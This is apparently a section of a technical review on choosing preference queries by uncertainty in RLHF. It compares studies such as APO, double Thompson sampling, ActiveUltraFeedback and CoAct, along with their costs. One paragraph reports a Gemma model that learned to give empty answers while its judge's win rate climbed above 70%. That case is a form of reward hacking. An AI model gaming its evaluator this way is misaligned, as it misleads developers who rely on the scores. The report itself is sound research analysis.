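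$$p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i^\top M^{-1} d_i$$

where $M$ is the information matrix for the entire pool. The program then takes the highest scores. A direction that many comparisons share has a large entry in $M$, which lowers the score of each. In the example, with the prior included, $M$ has 5.5 and 2 on its diagonal, so A and its copy score 0.41 and B scores 0.50. The batch of two is B with one of the copies, which is right. But copies always have equal scores, so in a larger batch, if one is comfortably above the cutoff, all of them are.

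In further experiments, the program could also compare answers to different prompts. This made labelling more efficient for all the methods, especially selection by closeness to 0.5. The gain is less certain to carry over to human labels, because a reward model can easily rank a poem against an answer about tax law, but a person may not find the comparison meaningful.

### Active Preference Optimization

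Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, provide a guarantee. Their algorithm, APO, queries the pair of answers, across all prompts, whose reward difference has the largest standard deviation under the information matrix, and refits after every label. Assume that the reward is linear in $d$ known features. Then the loss in reward on the worst prompt, from choosing the answer that the learned model ranks first, is at most of the order of

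$$d\sqrt{\kappa / T}$$

after $T$ labels, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the weights. Here $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, about 22 if reward differences can reach 3, and about 405 if they can reach 6.

The bound describes the rate of improvement, but it guarantees nothing useful for small datasets, such as one with 500 comparisons. With 4,096 features and $\kappa = 22$, it falls below 1 only after about 370 million labels.

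They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their construction, all prompts but one have the same feature difference between their two answers. Random selection almost certainly misses the odd prompt, so the learned reward relies on the common feature alone and picks the wrong answer for that prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time. APO would query the odd prompt by its second label. But the failure is confined to that prompt, where the model loses about 9 units of reward. The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001, so random selection does badly only if judged by its worst case.

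In their experiments, Das and colleagues use a batch version that selects the comparisons with the largest standard deviations and updates the matrix only when the batch is complete. The batch can therefore contain redundant comparisons, the problem BatchBALD was designed to avoid. The batch version also leaves out the weights $p(1-p)$, so the choice depends only on the features, not the labels.

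In an experiment on film reviews, a sentiment classifier labelled 5,000 comparisons. The text with the higher score was always preferred, so the labels contained no noise. A reward model trained on a selected 5% of the comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A language model trained with a reward model from a selected 10% beat one trained with the best random selection by 60 to 40.

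APO also won 60 to 40 on Anthropic's dialogue data, with 2,000 labels and another reward model as the judge. For this test, Das and colleagues deliberately built a pool with many near-ties, in which 4,500 of the 8,000 comparisons had a reward difference between −1 and 1. They point out that random selection is likely to do badly on such a pool, so the margin may be smaller on an ordinary one.

Since the practical rule ignores the labels, a developer could update the matrix after choosing each comparison, before sending the batch out. Adding a comparison to the batch would then immediately lower the standard deviation of any copy of it. The same method works for D-optimal design if the predictions stay fixed while the batch is assembled. Each update takes very little computing time compared with the labeller's time.

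## Does choosing queries by uncertainty save labels?

Researchers have used disagreement between reward models to choose preference queries since at least 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained an ensemble of reward models and asked people about the comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Choosing queries this way helped in some tasks but not in others, and Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that Christiano and colleagues found it sometimes made performance worse.

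Results with language models are just as mixed, ranging from a tenfold saving in labels to none. The studies also use "uncertainty" to mean different things. Some measure disagreement between plausible reward models, which is epistemic uncertainty. Others use the entropy or margin of a single model, and the failure of such a rule would not be evidence against Bayesian estimates.

### Finding the best of a hundred answers

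In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues had Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, write 100 answers to each prompt. A selection rule picked two of the answers, and a simulated labeller compared them. The labeller scored each answer with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's preference data, then drew the label at random using the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the two scores. After every 32 labels, the researchers updated a separate reward model, a small network on frozen Gemini Nano features.

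They compared four rules:

- passive sampling, which takes two answers at random;
- Boltzmann exploration, which favours answers with a high predicted reward and needs only a point estimate;
- infomax, which picks the pair whose preference probability varies most across samples from an epistemic neural network;
- double Thompson sampling, which uses the same kind of network to pick two answers that each have a chance of being the best.

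They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 100 new answers. The simulated labeller then compared that answer with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer queries than passive sampling, and beat infomax and Boltzmann exploration. According to a later paper from the same group, this and similar work cut the number of queries needed by a factor of two to five.

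Passive sampling does badly on this test because it rarely compares two strong answers. As a rough calculation, suppose that only five of the 100 answers have a realistic chance of being the best. Only 10 of the 4,950 possible pairs contain two of those five, so a random query picks such a pair about once in 500 labels. Infomax, like BALD, can also use labels on answers already known to be poor, as Dwaracherla and colleagues point out.

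Infomax and double Thompson sampling both use an epistemic neural network, so comparing them isolates the effect of how queries are chosen. Boltzmann exploration uses a point estimate, so switching from it to either of the other rules changes the reward model as well as the queries. Some of the gain over Boltzmann exploration may therefore come from a model that learns better from any data.

### A tenfold saving with several causes

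Two years later, the same group reported a much larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices simulated by a labeller built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their best algorithm matched ordinary offline training on 200,000.

They compared four algorithms, each of which adds something to the one before:

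| Algorithm | Answers that the labeller compares | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | From the starting model | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | From the latest model | Every 25,600 labels, from scratch |
| Online | From the current model | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | From the current model, chosen with the help of reward uncertainty | After every 64 labels |

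The tenfold figure compares the last algorithm with the first. It therefore includes the benefit of labelling the current model's answers, which doesn't require an uncertainty estimate. It also includes the effect of what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive constant added to each reinforcement signal. Without it, online training improved for a while and then collapsed, unless they lowered the learning rate or went back to an earlier version of the model, both of which cost performance. Only the difference between the last two algorithms measures what uncertainty contributes. (The ensemble in the last algorithm consists of small networks, while the others use a linear head, but giving the others a small network didn't help them.)

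Asghari and colleagues also expect a million labels with their algorithm to match a billion with offline training, which would be a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation, because their prompt set allowed 200,000 training labels. The offline curve would have to continue its current trend up to 5,000 times as many labels.

In both studies, the simulated labeller also evaluates the final answers. A method would therefore score higher for learning the labeller's quirks, which people might not share.

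### A Laplace posterior on a very small model

Cercola and colleagues used label budgets closer to those of small preference datasets. They applied a Laplace approximation to the roughly 512 weights of the reward head on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. PairRM, an existing reward model, labelled the pairs. The first answer in each query had the highest reward under a posterior sample. The second was chosen by a score that gave weight $\alpha$ to its probability of beating the first and weight $1-\alpha$ to the variance of the predicted preference between the two. The baseline compared two random answers from the same language model.

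With 1,400 labels, the baseline's reward model was right on 56.1% of test comparisons, averaged over three runs. The Bayesian version scored between 57.7% and 59.7%, depending on $\alpha$. With 3,500 labels, the baseline scored 54.9% and the Bayesian version between 58.7% and 63.5%.

The second result looks stronger but comes from a single run. Its baseline did slightly worse than the one with 1,400 labels, despite having two and a half times as many, which suggests that chance had a large effect. In the three-run experiment, the baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs. All ten Bayesian results are above their baselines, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

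It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the posterior. With 3,500 labels, the best setting was $\alpha = 1$, which ignores the variance and picks a rival that is likely to win. The posterior then matters only through the random sample used to pick the first answer. Running the same rule with a point estimate would show whether choosing strong answers is enough to produce the gain. The Laplace approximation covers only the head, although training changed about 6 million parameters, so the posterior leaves out uncertainty about most of the trained parameters.

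### When uncertainty rules do worse than chance

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest comparison of selection rules. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families wrote an answer, and an ensemble of small networks on a frozen backbone estimated each answer's reward and uncertainty. A rule then selected two answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The main prompt set, UltraFeedback, had about 60,000 prompts.

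They then used each finished dataset to train a separate reward model and to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. Here are the improvements over the starting model, in percentage points. The DPO column averages four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality, and the last column is accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Pair it selects | After DPO | Reward model |
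|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest bounds on the preference probability | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that may be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in reward | +12.0 | +33.9 |
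| MaxMin | The best and worst, after judging all 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen3 model | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points after DPO, or 2 points for reward models. By that standard, InfoMax and double Thompson sampling were both worse than random selection after DPO. For reward models, double Thompson sampling was clearly worse than random selection and InfoMax was about the same. Their own two rules, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, did much better. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules beat one trained on 60,000 random comparisons.

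This is a large saving, but it's doubtful that uncertainty produced it. MaxMin and DeltaQwen don't use uncertainty, and they did about as well after DPO. All four successful rules produce pairs with a large gap in quality between the two answers. DeltaQwen, which gave the best result after DPO, uses no labels. It always treats the 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's.

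BALD would give a low score to a pair with one excellent and one terrible answer, because the label is easy to predict. But a reward model learns only from the label, while DPO also trains the language model on the text of the answers. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, so such a pair can still be useful. Large gaps may also give a less noisy training signal, which is the simpler explanation Melikidze and colleagues offer.

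The reward-model results support the ensemble more strongly. There, DeltaQwen did far worse than random, and DeltaUCB beat every other rule, including MaxMin, which needs judgements on all 30 answers instead of two. The ensemble at least predicts which answers are good and bad without needing all those judgements. But a point estimate could predict this too, and none of the rules compared picks the pair with the largest gap predicted by a point estimate.

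InfoMax computes its bounds from a separate error bar for each answer, as *RewardUQ* does, so it wasn't a fair test of BALD either. A rule based on the variance of the reward difference might have chosen quite different pairs.

### Rules that use only one model

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the language model's own probabilities, without an ensemble or a posterior, to choose queries for DPO. Two studies from 2026 test versions of this idea and reach opposite conclusions.

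*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first keeps the prompts on which the model's answers have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. Neither step measures epistemic uncertainty. Answers to a request for a poem have high entropy because many poems are possible, however well the model has learned what people like. A large implicit reward difference means that a single model strongly favours one answer, but doesn't show whether another model that fits the data equally well would agree.

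The experiments fine-tuned four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples per dataset, three random seeds and several judges. Active selection showed no consistent advantage over random selection. On the harmlessness data and UltraFeedback, it had the higher average win rate in 9 of the 21 combinations of language model and judge. With GPT-5 models as judges, it had the lower win rate in all six combinations on these datasets. In the worst of these, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won 66% of comparisons against its starting point with active selection and 85% with random selection.

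The weaker judges' win rates are hard to trust. In one run, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to give shorter and shorter answers until all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. On the harmlessness data, random selection caused more of these collapses, and Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make fragile models more stable. But on UltraFeedback, with the same judge that caused the worst collapses, a Llama model lost 9 points of accuracy on standard tests when trained with active selection and gained 1 with random selection. The spread between seeds was 19 points, so this difference is weak evidence about which method is safer.

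Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, got better results on mathematics and physics questions. They bought 300 labels in each of four rounds, from GPT-5 with the correct answers in hand. Their main score is self-consistency: the model answers a question eight times, and the score is the share of its most common answer. This again comes from a single model. Here is the accuracy after four rounds, or 1,200 labels:

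| Model and test | Random | Preference and entropy rule | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 34.6% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 12.1% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct | 9.6% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 70.9% | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, WebInstruct | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

The middle column shows results for a rule that Xu and colleagues take from Muldrew and colleagues. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama reached 35.9% with 900 labels chosen by this rule, more than it reached with 1,200 chosen at random, so the rule saved at least a quarter of the labels. However, Xu and colleagues describe the rule's preference component as favouring pairs on which the model has low confidence, while Oh and colleagues cite the same source but pick pairs with the largest margin. The two studies may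 therefore have tested nearly opposite rules.

Most of CoAct's lead comes from also training on pairs that the model labels itself and on new questions that the model writes. Without these additions, Llama reached 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct. CoAct's choice of queries alone therefore changed the scores by +1.8, −0.1 and +3.9 points relative to random selection, and it did worse than the preference and entropy rule on all three.

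One part of CoAct does resemble an epistemic estimate. To find confident mistakes, it takes the questions on which the model's answers mostly agree and chooses those whose features lie farthest from questions already verified as correct. On GSM8K, 82.6% of the preference pairs found this way were wrong, compared with 70.4% when choosing the least consistent questions in the same group.

### The results side by side

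The table includes two earlier studies, because they used labels from people:

| Study | Score | Epistemic? | Labeller | Labels | Compared with random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Variance across an ensemble | Yes | People | Up to 4,096 | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues | BALD and prompt coverage | In part | People | Batches of 320 | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
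| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Double Thompson sampling | Yes | Simulated | Batches of 32 | Far fewer labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Ensemble of heads | Yes | Simulated | Under 20,000 | Matches 200,000 offline, partly for other reasons |
| Cercola and colleagues | Laplace on the head | Yes | Reward model | 1,400 | 1.6 to 3.6 points more accurate |
| Cercola and colleagues | Laplace on the head | Yes | Reward model | 3,500 | 3.8 to 8.6 points, single run |
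| Melikidze and colleagues | InfoMax, double Thompson sampling | Yes | Language model | About 60,000 | Worse after DPO |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Largest plausible gap | In part | Language model | 5,000 to 10,000 | Beats 60,000 random after DPO |
| Oh and colleagues | Entropy and reward margin | No | Reward models, GPT-5 | 10,000 | No consistent gain |
| Xu and colleagues | Self-consistency, selection only | No | GPT-5 with answers | 1,200 | −0.1 to 3.9 points more accurate |

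### Why the results conflict

Differences in the pool of candidate pairs might explain why only some studies saved labels, but they don't fit all the results. A selection rule can only find informative comparisons if the pool contains them. Gleave and Irving chose among ready-made pairs, considering only 16 at a time, while Dwaracherla and colleagues chose among 4,950 pairs of newly generated answers per prompt. But Melo and colleagues saved labels with a fixed pool, and Oh and colleagues saved none with newly generated answers. Answers from one model may also be too similar for the choice of pair to matter much. Oh and colleagues suspect something similar, that a random pair of the current model's answers is already a good query. However, Melikidze and colleagues had answers from 30 very different models, and double Thompson sampling still did worse than random selection.

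Label noise doesn't explain the pattern either. The simulated labellers of Dwaracherla and colleagues and of Asghari and colleagues made random choices, yet both groups report large savings. GPT-5 makes few mistakes when given the correct answers, and selection alone gained little with it as the labeller. Still, simulated noise is easier to handle than human disagreement. It comes from a single set of scores and exactly follows the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model also assumes. People disagree because they want different things. All the studies in the table since Melo and colleagues used a model as the labeller, so they give no direct evidence of how well their rules would work with such disagreement. Zhao and Jun's small but consistent gain on Anthropic's human labels is more encouraging.

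Oh and colleagues blame the strength of modern backbones, which they say have little left to learn from preference data. But selection rules help only when a model has room to improve, and a strong model can have plenty of room on a hard task. The GSM8K results seem to support Oh and colleagues, since the best and worst methods were 9 points apart with Llama, which started at 24%, but only 1.3 points apart with Qwen3, which started at 88%. On WebInstruct, however, the preference and entropy rule gained 8.4 points over random selection with Qwen3 and only 5.3 with Llama. Asghari and colleagues also report their large saving with a bigger model than any that Oh and colleagues tried.

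The outcome that each study measures explains more. Double Thompson sampling, the clearest case, won in one study and lost in another. It won when Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether the reward model could pick the best of many answers, because it collects labels only on answers that could be the best. It lost when Melikidze and colleagues trained on its pairs with DPO, which did better when a strong answer was paired with a weak one. They checked the datasets and found that double Thompson sampling had paired good answers with other good answers. InfoMax also did worse than random selection after DPO, but not on RewardBench 2.

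The best way to select queries also depends on the fine-tuning method. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related methods, IPO and SimPO, random selection and double Thompson sampling did very well if given a large dataset, while DeltaQwen, the winner under DPO, fell well behind. Findings about query selection for DPO therefore don't necessarily apply to other preference-learning methods.

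The baselines also differ. Asghari and colleagues' main baseline takes two answers from a model that stays fixed while labels are collected. The baselines used by Cercola and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues take two answers from the current model, which makes them harder to beat. The active-learning test in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* had no random control for each method. Tuning may also matter, because a selection rule with its own settings has more chances to do well by luck than random selection, which has no settings. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the selection rules as well as the training, and Asghari and colleagues developed each of their algorithms by trial and error.

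A fair test of epistemic uncertainty would change only the rule for choosing queries and keep the candidates, the reward model and the training the same. One of the rules compared would use the same model's average prediction without its spread. Of these studies, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* comes closest, but its point-estimate rule uses a different reward model.

### What the savings have to pay for

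Active selection requires repeated training. If the developer retrains from scratch after each of $m$ equal batches, training processes $(m+1)/2$ times as many examples in total as a single run at the end. With 1,400 labels, that is 4 times as many for batches of 200 and about 22 times as many for batches of 32. The extra computation hardly matters for a small head on stored features, but it does for adapters or full fine-tuning. Updating the existing model instead, as Asghari and colleagues do, avoids most of it.

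Generating candidate answers also takes computation. Dwaracherla and colleagues generate 100 answers for every two they compare. Melikidze and colleagues generate 30 per prompt, or about 1.8 million answers for 60,000 prompts. They say their method saves annotation rather than computation. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a cycle of choosing queries and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

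A twentyfold slowdown matters less when labels are expensive. Suppose every label carries this overhead, a GPU costs \$3 an hour, and a person earning \$20 an hour takes five minutes per comparison. Each label then costs \$1.67 and the extra computation about 14 cents, so active selection breaks even if it saves 8% of the labels. If a language model provides labels for a cent each, active selection has to save about 90% of them. The case for active selection is therefore strongest with expensive human experts and weakest with automatic labellers, which most of the recent experiments use.

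The other drawback appears when the developer later wants to reuse the labels for a new model. Unlike random data, actively chosen data depends on what one model didn't know at the time. *ActiveUltraFeedback* provides some evidence on whether such data transfers, because the ensemble that chose the data was not one of the models trained on it. Its datasets of pairs with large quality gaps worked well for both a new reward model and a fine-tuned language model, so chosen data can transfer. But those pairs are useful to almost any model. The experiment doesn't test pairs chosen for one model's particular weaknesses, or measure how much better each model would have done with data chosen for itself.

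This could easily cancel a moderate saving. If active selection reduces the labels needed from 1,000 to 670, but the next model needs another 330 to cover what the first model's queries missed, the developer has collected 1,000 labels, as many as random selection would have needed for both models. With the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues report, the developer could collect 100 new labels for each of the next nine models before the total reached 1,000.
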